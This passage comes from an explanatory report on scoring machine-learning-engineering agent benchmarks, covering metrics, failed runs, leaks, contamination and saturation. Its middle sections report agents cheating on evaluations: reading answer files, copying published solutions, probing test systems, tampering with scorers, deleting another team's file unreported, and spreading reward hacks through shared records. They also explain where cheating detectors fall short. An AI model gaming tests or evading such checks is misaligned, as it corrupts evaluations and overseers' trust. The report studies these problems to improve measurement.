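Agents can also be ranked without any human or baseline score. Qiang and colleagues use Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They treat each competition as a match between two models, and the model with the better score wins. They then fit the ratings that best explain all the wins and losses. A model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating it.

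Elo depends only on which of two scores is better, so the scale of the metric does not affect it and a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. In MLE-Dojo's language competitions, GPT-4o had a slightly higher average HumanRank than DeepSeek-R1, 30.0% against 28.5%, but its Elo rating was 200 points lower, which implies that DeepSeek-R1 would win about three matches in four. This could happen if GPT-4o did very well in a few competitions and narrowly lost most of the others. In that case, the better agent depends on whether the user wants occasional excellent results or a small advantage most of the time.

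MLE-Dojo's third measure is the area under the performance profile. For each task, it divides the agent's score by the best agent's, or the reverse when higher scores are better, so that the best agent gets a ratio of 1 and weaker agents get larger ones. The profile plots the share of tasks on which the agent's ratio is at or below each value. An agent that is always close to the best has a curve that rises early, which gives it a large area.

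The raw metric still matters here. An agent with an AUC of 0.91, when the best agent has 0.925, has a ratio of 1.02. If both scores are errors, 0.2 against 0.1, the ratio is 2. Differences on error metrics can therefore dominate the result, a weakness that Qiang and colleagues acknowledge. (They use logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the imbalance without removing it.)

Elo ratings and performance profiles also depend on which agents take part. A new agent that beats the existing agents on several tasks changes their ratios even though their submissions are the same. A percentile or a share of the gap closed does not depend on the other agents, because its reference scores are fixed.

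These measures all assess prediction quality. Newer schemes also weight an agent's rank by data type, or add a constraint pass rate, which is the share of a task's stated modelling rules that the agent's final code follows.

### Runs that produce nothing valid

The valid-submission rate is the share of attempts that end with a file the grading program accepts. It tests only reliability, since a copy of Kaggle's sample submission would count as valid.

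Developers then have to decide how failed attempts affect the other measures. MLE-bench counts each one as an attempt without a medal. Leaving failures out would make unreliable agents look much better, as the 2024 results for four models with AIDE show:

| Model | Valid submissions | Medals, all attempts | Medals, valid attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
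| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% |

The last column is the any-medal rate divided by the valid-submission rate. o1-preview won medals more than five times as often as Llama over all attempts, but less than twice as often over valid attempts only. The valid-only rates are also not directly comparable, because an agent that fails to make a valid submission on most tasks probably succeeds on the easier ones. Its average therefore covers an easier set of competitions than the average of an agent that nearly always makes a valid submission.

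In NatureBench, leaving out failures changes which agent comes first. GPT-5.5 received a valid score on 84.4% of tasks. On most of the others, a judge model rejected its submission for taking shortcuts. Its median gap was +0.001 on the tasks with valid scores, the best of any agent. When all tasks are counted, its median falls to −0.055, below the −0.007 of Claude Opus 4.7, which had a valid score on every task.

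The penalty for a failed task must be large enough that failing doesn't score better than a poor valid result. NatureBench sets the gap for a failed task to −1, which is better than many valid results, so GPT-5.5's mean improves from −3.14 to −2.81 when failures are included. If the mean were the main measure, an agent could raise its score by submitting nothing whenever it expected a gap below −1.

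MLE-Dojo's performance profiles keep a failed model from scoring better than a valid one by giving it twice the ratio of the worst valid model, up to a limit of 100. A failed model therefore ranks below any valid one whose ratio is under that limit. Medals and percentiles, which compare agents with a human leaderboard, have the practical advantage that this problem barely arises, because no valid submission can score below zero.

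### Several attempts at the same task

Evaluators also have to decide how to combine repeated attempts at a task. The any-medal rate averages over them. Another measure, pass@*k*, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent made *n* attempts at a competition and *c* of them won a medal, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures. Chan and colleagues calculate pass@*k* for each competition and average the results.

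Suppose an agent makes three attempts and one succeeds. With *k* = 1, two of the three possible picks are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. With *k* = 2, one of the three possible pairs contains only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. With *k* = 3, every selection includes the successful attempt, so pass@3 is 1.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can have quite different values at higher *k*. Suppose each makes three attempts at each of three competitions. The first agent wins a medal on one attempt in every competition, while the second wins on all three attempts in one competition and never in the others. Both have a pass@1 of 1/3, but pass@2 is 2/3 for the first agent and 1/3 for the second.

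In the MLE-bench experiments, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% at pass@1 to 34.1% at pass@8. GPT-4o's rose from 8.7% at pass@1 to 17.0% at pass@6, about the same as o1-preview's rate with a single attempt. Both agents could therefore win medals in many competitions where they usually failed. Chan and colleagues based these estimates on 16 attempts per competition for o1-preview and 36 for GPT-4o. Most of their experiments used three attempts, which is too few to calculate pass@8.

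Other benchmarks report the best of several attempts without calling it pass@*k*. The 9.3% in *MLRC-Bench* comes from the best of eight trials, and Qiang and colleagues use the better of two runs. Liu and colleagues instead average eight runs. An agent's best score from eight attempts will normally be higher than its average over eight, so scores are comparable only if they use the same number of attempts and combine them in the same way.

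Pass@*k* and best-of-several scores also depend on knowing which attempt was best. On a real problem, the agent or its user has to choose without seeing the hidden answers. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore report two scores, one for the submission with the agent's best validation score and one for the submission with the best hidden test score. The difference, called the selection gap, was 1.9 percentile points when the agent made all its submissions in one long session and 6.8 points when it started afresh for each attempt. Within a single session, the agent tended to reuse the same validation procedure, which probably made its validation scores easier to compare.

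The gap between choosing by validation score and choosing with the hidden answers can be large enough to cancel the benefit of extra attempts. On the 14 tasks used to test delegation, Brilliantov and colleagues also ran three sessions side by side and let them exchange messages. Choosing by validation score gave an any-medal rate of 33.3%, while choosing with the hidden answers would have given 53.0%. A single session that made its own choice reached 55.7%.

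## How scores are inflated by leaks, rule-breaking and memorised solutions

Medal rates and percentiles are valid measures of an agent's ability only if good hidden test scores come from good models. But an agent can score well because its files contained the answers (label leakage), because it broke the benchmark's rules, or because its backbone model was trained on the competition and its solutions (contamination). These causes need different remedies. Correcting the files stops a leak but doesn't remove solutions the model has memorised, and an agent can benefit from a leak without breaking any rule.

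### Test answers left in the files

MLE-bench's code repository includes the maintainers' list of known faults, which covers 11 of the 75 competitions. In four of those, the files given to the agent reveal the test answers.

| Competition | Fault | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue images | test files include the answers in another form | too high |
| Smartphone positioning | test files include the reference positions | too high |
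| Gesture recognition | test files still carry their labels | too high |
| Requests for free pizza | one data column reveals the outcome | too high |
| Speech recognition | the same speakers appear in training and test data; the test set has too many kinds of label | unclear |
| Magnetic interaction between atoms | structures of the test molecules are missing | too low |
| Catheters in chest X-rays | columns are missing from the sample submission | unclear |
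| Neutrino detection | the data fails an integrity check | none, if the data is sound |
| Toxic comments and two practice competitions on tabular data | the top and median human scores are almost the same | medals depend on tiny differences |

Three of the four leaks come from the way MLE-bench rebuilds its test sets. It turns some training examples into test examples, and their answers may be stored in more than one place, so the preparation script has to remove every copy. In the kidney competition, where entrants mark the organ's filtering units in microscope images, the script removed the encoded answers but left the outlines of the same units. For smartphone positioning, it deleted the table of true positions but not the recording from which the organisers had calculated them. For gesture recognition, it passed on a whole archive of labelled examples unchanged.

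The pizza leak can inflate an agent's score even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. The task is to predict whether someone's online request for a free pizza succeeded, and one of the columns reveals the answer. An agent that passes every column to its model, as a beginner might, will see an almost perfect validation score and have good reason to submit. The maintainers think this competition should be dropped.

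Each competition accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the any-medal rate, so the four leaks can add at most 5.3 points. MLE-bench Lite includes only one of the four affected competitions, the pizza competition, so the limit there is 4.5 points. The effect is smaller for any agent that would have won some of these medals without the leaks.

Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four tasks before comparing their plain agent with other harnesses. They fixed the leaks in the kidney, smartphone and gesture competitions. (The pizza competition was not among their 30 tasks.) In the fourth task, the competition on atoms, the original script had kept the three-dimensional structures of only the training molecules. Kaggle had also given entrants the structures of the test molecules, and the task may be impossible without them. The repairs changed the files given to the agent but kept the same split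 and hidden answers.

Their results suggest that the plain agent made little use of the leaks. Its any-medal rate was 59.4% on 29 tasks with the original files, and 62.5% on the same tasks plus one more after the repairs. If three of its medals had depended on the leaks, the repairs could have lowered the rate by about ten points. This is weak evidence, because the restored molecules and the extra task could have hidden a drop, and other agents may behave differently.

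### Why the faults are still there

The maintainers had already received leaderboard entries when they listed these faults. They postponed the fixes because correcting the files would have made old and new scores incomparable. They plan to release all the fixes together in a second version and add a leaderboard column to distinguish the versions. Until then, they ask developers to keep including the faulty competitions in their overall scores.

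On October 1, 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues reported that the original scripts still contained the faults. There is no sign of a public version 2. OpenAI uses MLE-Bench Revised in its own safety testing, and the revised benchmark has not replaced the public leaderboard.

Leaving the files unchanged gives every agent the same tasks, but the comparison is not fair if some agents use the leaks and others don't. The maintainers could make it fairer without any new runs by publishing a second score that excludes the four leaking competitions, since leaderboard entries already include grading reports for each competition.

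They chose a weaker measure, a column headed "Known Leakage". For entries submitted after April 24, 2025, they mark this column when the developers say their agent uses leaked test labels. An unmarked entry may therefore come from an agent that used no leaks, or from developers who didn't notice the leakage or didn't report it. A mark also doesn't show how many competitions were affected.

The two highest entries, both from February 2026, have the mark. The first is 16 points ahead of the best unmarked entries, far more than the four known leaks could explain. The second is only 1.3 points ahead of them. One competition is worth that much, so a single leaked medal could account for its place.

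### Rules and detectors

MLE-bench forbids agents to label the test examples by hand because Chan and colleagues wanted to stop them from reciting test labels that their backbone model had memorised. The rule also prevents a language model from, for example, reading a few hundred online comments and marking the insulting ones itself, which would test its reading rather than its engineering. Agents may not look up other people's solutions, which are easy to find on Kaggle and the code-sharing site GitHub.

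Two tools check for violations. The log inspector gives the records of a run to a language model and asks it three questions:

- Did the agent write the submission by hand, without using a model to make the predictions?
- Did it call another company's language model for help?
- Did it try to reach data, code or other resources without permission?

Chan and colleagues ran the inspector on every medal-winning submission from 2024. It flagged 14.1% of those by o1-preview as written by hand, and 11.8% of those by Llama 3.1 405B for trying to reach unauthorised resources. People then reviewed the flags and judged all of them to be false alarms. (The paper's main text gives the inspecting model as GPT-4o, and its appendix as the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

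This review showed that the inspector raises too many alarms. It did not show how many violations the inspector misses, because nobody checked the unflagged runs in the same way or tested the inspector on runs known to contain cheating. The absence of confirmed violations is therefore some evidence against blatant cheating, such as an agent typing out a table of answers, but little evidence against subtler kinds.

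The second tool, Dolos, is a program that universities use to detect copied coursework. It ignores variable and function names, breaks each program into overlapping sequences of 23 code elements, and measures how many sequences two programs share. Chan and colleagues compared each submission with the 50 top public notebooks for its competition. They would have disqualified and reviewed any submission over 60% similar to a notebook, but no medal-winning submission reached that level.

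The 60% threshold catches wholesale copying but can miss a short program copied from a long one, and agents' programs are typically much shorter than Kaggle notebooks. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, Dolos by default divides the number of distinct sequences the two programs share by the number that appear in either program. If all 200 distinct sequences in an agent's program come from a notebook that has 2,000, the similarity is only 200/2,000, or 10%. A program with fewer than 60% as many distinct sequences as the notebook can never be flagged on this measure.

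### How often current agents cheat

The models with a clean record in 2024 are now two years old. Since then, several groups have measured cheating by newer agents, mostly on cybersecurity problems and general computer work. Their results make it unsafe to assume that a current agent follows the rules, although they are not cheating rates for MLE-bench.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks covers cheating by 20 models. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below come from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

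| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread is very large, even between models from the same company. If agents behaved this way on MLE-bench, two of them could win the same number of medals after doing very different amounts of honest work.

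However, Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than the one that matters for a leaderboard. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, without reporting it. This is bad conduct, but it wouldn't raise a score on hidden test data. A rate of 4.1% on these scenarios therefore doesn't mean that 4.1% of a model's medals would be undeserved.

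Tests of hacking skill are open to cheating because each task has a hidden answer that an agent can reach without solving the task as intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that a model may seem to have a capability when it has only exploited the task or its environment. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took shortcuts or prohibited actions, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

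The most useful study for judging benchmark scores is Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, because it measured how much cheating inflated the results. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, the agents passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The honest success rate was therefore

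41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%.

Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. The agents searched the internet for published solutions, read the test system's answer files and probed the surrounding software.

Earlier audits found far less cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The newer models may cheat more, or the newer audit may have been more thorough. Either way, low rates in older audits, including the 2024 audit of MLE-bench, are weak evidence that newer agents rarely cheat.

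Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. The agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. MLE-bench's instructions already forbid looking at other people's solutions and threaten disqualification for plagiarism, so they probably reduce cheating on that benchmark to some extent. Chan and colleagues also ask developers to report whether their agent had internet access. Cutting off access would prevent web searches but would not stop agents from probing the test system.

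Cheating rates can also differ sharply between tests of models from the same developer. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have made progress, but METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions, so their results can't be used to measure any improvement.

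The nearest figure for research-style machine learning comes from NatureBench, where a judge model rejected GPT-5.5's work for taking shortcuts on between 8% and 16% of tasks. MLE-bench's grading program has no such judge and would give a medal to any file with a good enough score. The developers are responsible for running the detectors.

How often agents cheat may depend on the harness as well as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on groups of agents that shared a record of their work. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat was only a partial deterrent, and 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted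 cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Many machine learning engineering harnesses keep this kind of record, sharing it between agents or carrying it from one attempt to the next. A harness that stores its best-scoring programs and builds on them could spread a shortcut through a whole run. Vaid did not test MLE-bench harnesses, so this is only a risk to check for.

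Improving detection would need a way to measure how much cheating detectors miss. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspectors and language-model judges can be unreliable, and instead adds shortcuts to the tasks that leave a detectable trace when an agent uses them. MLE-bench's maintainers could do something similar with a decoy file of wrong answers. A submission that matched the decoy would show that the agent had copied it, without anyone having to interpret the agent's logs. This would catch only agents that used the decoy, but it would give a minimum rate of cheating that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

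### What a model may remember

Contamination is harder to detect than a leak or a broken rule because it happens before the run begins. Most MLE-bench competitions ended years ago, and their descriptions, winning strategies and code are public. The rebuilt test sets come from Kaggle's public training data, so their answers have also been available to download since each competition opened.

Models can memorise such data. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset on the passengers of the *Titanic*, and it reproduced several more. The rule against filling in answers by hand prohibits the most direct way of using memorised data to win a medal, but it does not stop an agent from remembering which approach won.

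Chan and colleagues tested for this in two ways in 2024, both with GPT-4o. They first measured how familiar the base model was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and tends to assign higher probabilities to text it saw in training. Familiarity with a document was

average of P(token | all earlier tokens),

and they averaged this over the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually by winners explaining their methods. They compared it with the agent's score, on a scale where the sample submission is 0 and the gold threshold is 1. They found no correlation.

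This test could only have detected an advantage that grew with familiarity, so it would have missed one that was about the same everywhere, as one would expect if the model had read about all 75 competitions. The measure of familiarity is also crude, because a post full of stock phrases gets high probabilities even if the model has never seen it. A famous competition may be both more familiar and harder, which could hide a real benefit.

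The second test used versions of all 75 descriptions rewritten by hand to remove the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and everything not strictly needed. If GPT-4o had been matching familiar descriptions to memorised solutions, its score should have fallen. Its any-medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

The difference is tiny, but the uncertainty is not. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is

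√(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 points,

and a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points. The experiment is compatible with no effect at all, and also with recognition of the description accounting for more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The datasets stayed the same, too, so a model could still have recognised a competition from its column names or images.

Chan and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect on their results, but wisely did not claim the same for later models. GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid submission file, and an agent that cannot get its code to run gains little from remembering the winning solutions. A stronger agent can make much more use of the same memory. The training data of models trained since October 2024 may also include MLE-bench's own code and published results.

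In 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues checked for copied code by comparing each of 1,350 public solutions to their 30 competitions with every program saved from their plain agent's runs, a total of 924,750 pairs. They measured containment, the share of the smaller program that also appears in the larger one, to avoid the weakness of the default Dolos score. Containment is 100% in the earlier example of 200 sequences copied from 2,000. They also recorded the longest unbroken match.

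The baseline was the similarity between pairs of human solutions. A pair of agent and human solutions was flagged only if both its containment and its longest match exceeded the 95th percentile for human pairs, and no pair met both conditions. The 99th percentile of containment was 2.0% for agent-human pairs and 45.3% for human pairs.

Kaggle users often borrow from each other's notebooks, so an agent could copy a fair amount and still look original against the human baseline. But 2.0% is low even without that comparison. Most of the pairs came from different competitions, where copying would not be expected, so the percentiles alone could miss a few copied programs. The absence of flags is stronger evidence because the rule applied to each pair separately.

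Brilliantov and colleagues ran a second check that could detect similar code even when the wording differed. They used a language model to convert chunks of code into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the code is similar. This time they compared only solutions to the same competition. On one of their measures, typical similarity was slightly higher between agent and human (0.773) than between two humans (0.735). At the 99th percentile, it was lower between agent and human (0.919) than between two humans (0.968). Near-copies would show up at that upper end, so this result is also evidence against copying. The higher typical value could mean that the agent favours standard methods, or that it remembers what people did in that competition.

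Neither check can distinguish those two explanations, because an agent can remember a strategy and write fresh code for it. In the same study, for example, the plain agent used pseudo-labelling in a competition to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. This trick, popular on Kaggle, uses a model's predictions for unlabelled test images as extra training data. The agent used it in separate runs with two backbone models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as independent rediscovery, but both models could have read about the trick in the same public posts.

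Remembering a general technique is not necessarily contamination. Human engineers learn pseudo-labelling by reading about it, and it works on many problems. A score is inflated when the agent remembers something that helps only with that competition, such as a quirk of its data or the exact combination of models that won. Comparing code cannot distinguish these two kinds of memory. The plain agent's results on NatureBench cannot do so either, because the benchmark's tasks come from papers from about 2022 to 2025 that the models may have read. Testing the same agent on competitions that opened after its backbone model's training data ended would give better evidence.

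## When a fixed leaderboard stops separating agents

Even when no agent cheats, scores can be a poor guide to which agent is better. When the best agents finish within a few points of one another, luck, hardware or the choice of competitions may determine their order. A benchmark can saturate in this way long before any agent gets close to 100%.

### MLE-bench scores since 2024

Scores on the public leaderboard rose quickly for sixteen months. Except for Disarray, each entry below set or matched the record among unflagged entries at the time:

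| Date | Harness | Backbone model | Any-medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% ± 0.8 |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% ± 1.2 |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% ± 3.6 |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% ± 2.5 |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% ± 1.3 |
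| February 2026 | Disarray (flagged for leakage) | four models together | 77.8% ± 0.4 |

(The first figure is slightly higher than the 16.9% that Chan and colleagues published.)

Disarray's score is not comparable with the others. The maintainers disqualified Disarray for using feedback from the hidden test set and now list it in a separate table, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, a developer's request to add an entry (warlockee, 2026). The request also refers to an April 24, 2026 note that paused new submissions.

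Later results therefore come from developers' own papers. In August, *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported 70.2% ± 1.2 on all 75 competitions for a harness of the same name. The same month, *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) reported 64.9% for Iris, an agent that ran for 12 hours instead of 24. Not all of these papers follow the leaderboard's rules. *Praxist* (2026), for example, ran each competition once, so it gives no estimate of how much its medal rates vary by chance.

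On MLE-bench Lite, the leading agents are even closer together. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) lists public entries from June 2026 with medal rates of 75.8% and 80.3%, a difference equivalent to one of the 22 competitions. The paper's own agent, HASTE, won medals in 17 competitions (77.3%), but it did so over several phases, saving skills for reuse as it went. In a single pass without saved skills, it won medals in only nine.

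The medal rate for Orze, the entry that warlockee proposed, is 90.9% or 86.4% depending on which competition fills one of the 22 places. The request lists 20 medals in 22 competitions from a single run. That list omits the taxi fare competition, where Orze won no medal, and includes a gold medal from a competition outside the Lite set. In the request, warlockee attributes the taxi fare result to a grading fault. On the official 22 competitions, Orze has 19 medals.

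### How large a gap has to be

With each competition worth 1.3 points on the full benchmark, MLEvolve's lead over ML-Master 2.0 is less than four competitions.

The "±" figures are standard errors across repeated runs, usually three. A 95% confidence interval normally extends about two standard errors each way, but three runs give such a poor estimate of their own spread that the correct multiplier is 4.3. If MLEvolve made three runs, its interval is

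61.3 ± 4.3 × 1.33, or about 56% to 67%.

A very small standard error can also occur by chance. Disarray's score on the Lite set is listed as 90.91% ± 0.00 because Disarray won the same number of medals in all three runs, but a fourth run might have given a different total.

Repeating the runs also shows only how much a score varies on these 75 competitions, not how much it depends on which competitions were chosen. That is enough to compare how many medals agents win on MLE-bench, but another 75 competitions might have given a different answer about which agent is better at machine learning engineering.

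The extra uncertainty can be several times larger than the published error. ScienceFlow won an average of 52.7 medals per run, and 54 competitions yielded a medal in at least one of its three runs. It must therefore have won medals in almost the same competitions each time. If each competition is close to a sure win or a sure loss, and the 75 are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is

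√(0.702 × 0.298 / 75) ≈ 5.3 points,

compared with the reported 1.2. A 95% interval would run from about 60% to 81%. The 75 competitions are not really a random sample, since engineers picked them by hand, so this is only a rough guide.

Comparisons between two agents on the same competitions are more precise, because only the competitions where their results differ affect the gap. Suppose agent A wins medals in eight competitions where B fails, and B wins medals in four where A fails. A leads by four competitions, or 5.3 points. If the two were equally likely to win each of those twelve, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. A would need to win ten of the twelve, for a lead of 10.7 points, to bring that probability below 5%.

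The problem is worse with smaller sets of tasks. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports an any-medal rate of 85.7% on seven Lite competitions with one run each. That is a medal in six of the seven, and one more failure would have lowered the rate to 71.4%.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studies saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because scores may separate again as models improve.

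Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

*S* is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. They count values of at least 0.7 as high saturation. The standard error is

SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^α),

where *n* is the number of test items. The usual formula has α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which treats a benchmark with 10,000 items as if it had 100, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results.

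The choice of α has a large effect on *S*. In February 2026, the best unflagged entry on the MLE-bench leaderboard scored 61.3% and the fifth-best scored 52.0%. With α = 0.5, the standard error is 23.7 points and *S* is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With α = 1, the standard error is 8.1 points and *S* is 0.26, which counts as low.

Akhtar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their own data. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 kept the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. Their headline result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, therefore depends on the formula. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it measures only how closely the top models cluster and cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

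High saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index, because a larger *n* reduces the standard error and so lowers *S*. Adding items is still useful for benchmark builders, since it makes small differences easier to detect.

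Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test data resisted saturation no better than public ones, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it. This makes sense in principle, because hiding the answers stops models from memorising them but not from becoming good at the task. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four private ones would all be unsaturated by chance one time in sixteen. Even a perfect record would therefore have been weak evidence that secrecy helps, so this result is not a good reason to publish test answers.

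Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues caution that age is hard to separate from construction method.

### Ranking agents in tiers

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, propose replacing ranks with tiers, groups of agents that the benchmark cannot separate. They start with the top agent and work down the ranking. Each agent joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new tier.

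The significance test compares agents task by task. Dong and colleagues shuffle the agents' names within each task and record the largest difference between any two agents, to see how large a difference chance could produce. They count a real difference as significant only if it is larger than the shuffles normally produce. This keeps the probability of even one false tier to about 5%, which testing each pair separately would not do.

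Their clearest example of saturation comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. The top ten agents each solve 76% to 80% of the tasks. None of the 45 pairs differs significantly, so the ten form a single tier. The statistical test can detect a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between agents ranked next to each other is 1.4 points.

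Grading errors make the ranking even less reliable. When other researchers strengthened the tests that check each fix, the new tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously accepted solutions. Correcting the scores reversed the order of eight of the 18 pairs of agents that had adjacent ranks and were not tied. Deleting the same share of successes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of adjacent agents was essentially noise.

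MLE-bench separates agents better. Dong and colleagues analysed 27 agents on 74 of its competitions, and medals divided the top ten into four tiers, so some neighbours are still tied. Their version of the saturation index is 0.10, much lower than the 0.86 calculated above. They estimate noise from the differences on individual tasks, so a competition that is hard for every agent does not add to it. The choice of agents also affects the index. If their data includes Disarray, the gap between first and fifth place is about 18 points instead of nine.

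### Pass marks and graded credit

Dong and colleagues argue that much apparent saturation comes from pass marks such as medal thresholds, which give no extra credit to an agent that far exceeds them.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of a pass mark on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. The benchmark's official score has no pass mark and separates the top ten models into three tiers. When they instead counted a run as a success if it beat the median human, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and the pass mark counted them all equally, however far above the median they scored.

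Raising the pass mark did not solve the problem, because a single pass mark separates only agents whose ability is close to it. When the standard was the contest winner's score, the top ten models released after 2025 formed two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest.

Graded credit gives more points for better results, including results above the human reference. Dong and colleagues derive their formula from two requirements. Let *J* be a positive quantity for which more is better, such as a program's speed, and let *J*_base be the speed of a simple baseline. First, the score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it can depend only on the ratio *x* = *J*/*J*_base. Second, credit should add up when improvements combine. If one change doubles the speed and another triples the result, the total credit for a sixfold gain should be the credit for doubling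 plus the credit for tripling:

*f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, *f*(*x*) = *k* log *x*. Choosing *k* so that a human or expert reference *J*_ref scores 1 gives

*s* = log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base).

They then set negative scores to 0 and scores above 3 to 3. An invalid result also scores 0.

Suppose an expert makes a program twice as fast as the baseline. An agent that makes it four times as fast scores log 4 / log 2 = 2. Agents that make it eight times and a hundred times as fast both score 3, because the score is capped at 3.

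The upper limit, set at 3 by convention, keeps a single task from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on speeding up software, the expert improved the speed by only 0.1% on one task. Dividing by the logarithm of such a small speedup produces very large scores, and without a limit that task would account for a third of the total.

The second requirement is also a choice. Cutting a program's running time from 100 seconds to 50 earns the same credit as cutting it from 50 to 25, although the first saves twice as much time. Someone who pays for computing by the second might prefer a score based on time saved. The logarithm follows from caring about ratios, and the derivation doesn't establish that everyone should.

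Ratios have no clear meaning for Kaggle metrics such as AUC, so Dong and colleagues instead score an agent by the share of the gap between baseline and reference that it closes, as MLRC-Bench does. The score has the same limits of 0 and 3. On MLE-bench, the baseline is the median human submission and the reference is the gold medal threshold. If the median AUC is 0.88 and the gold threshold is 0.92, an agent with an AUC of 0.91 scores 0.75.

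The table compares three ways of scoring the same runs. "Capped credit" increases with performance up to the reference, then stays constant. Each cell shows the number of tiers among the top ten agents, with the saturation index in brackets.

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Pass mark | Capped credit | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
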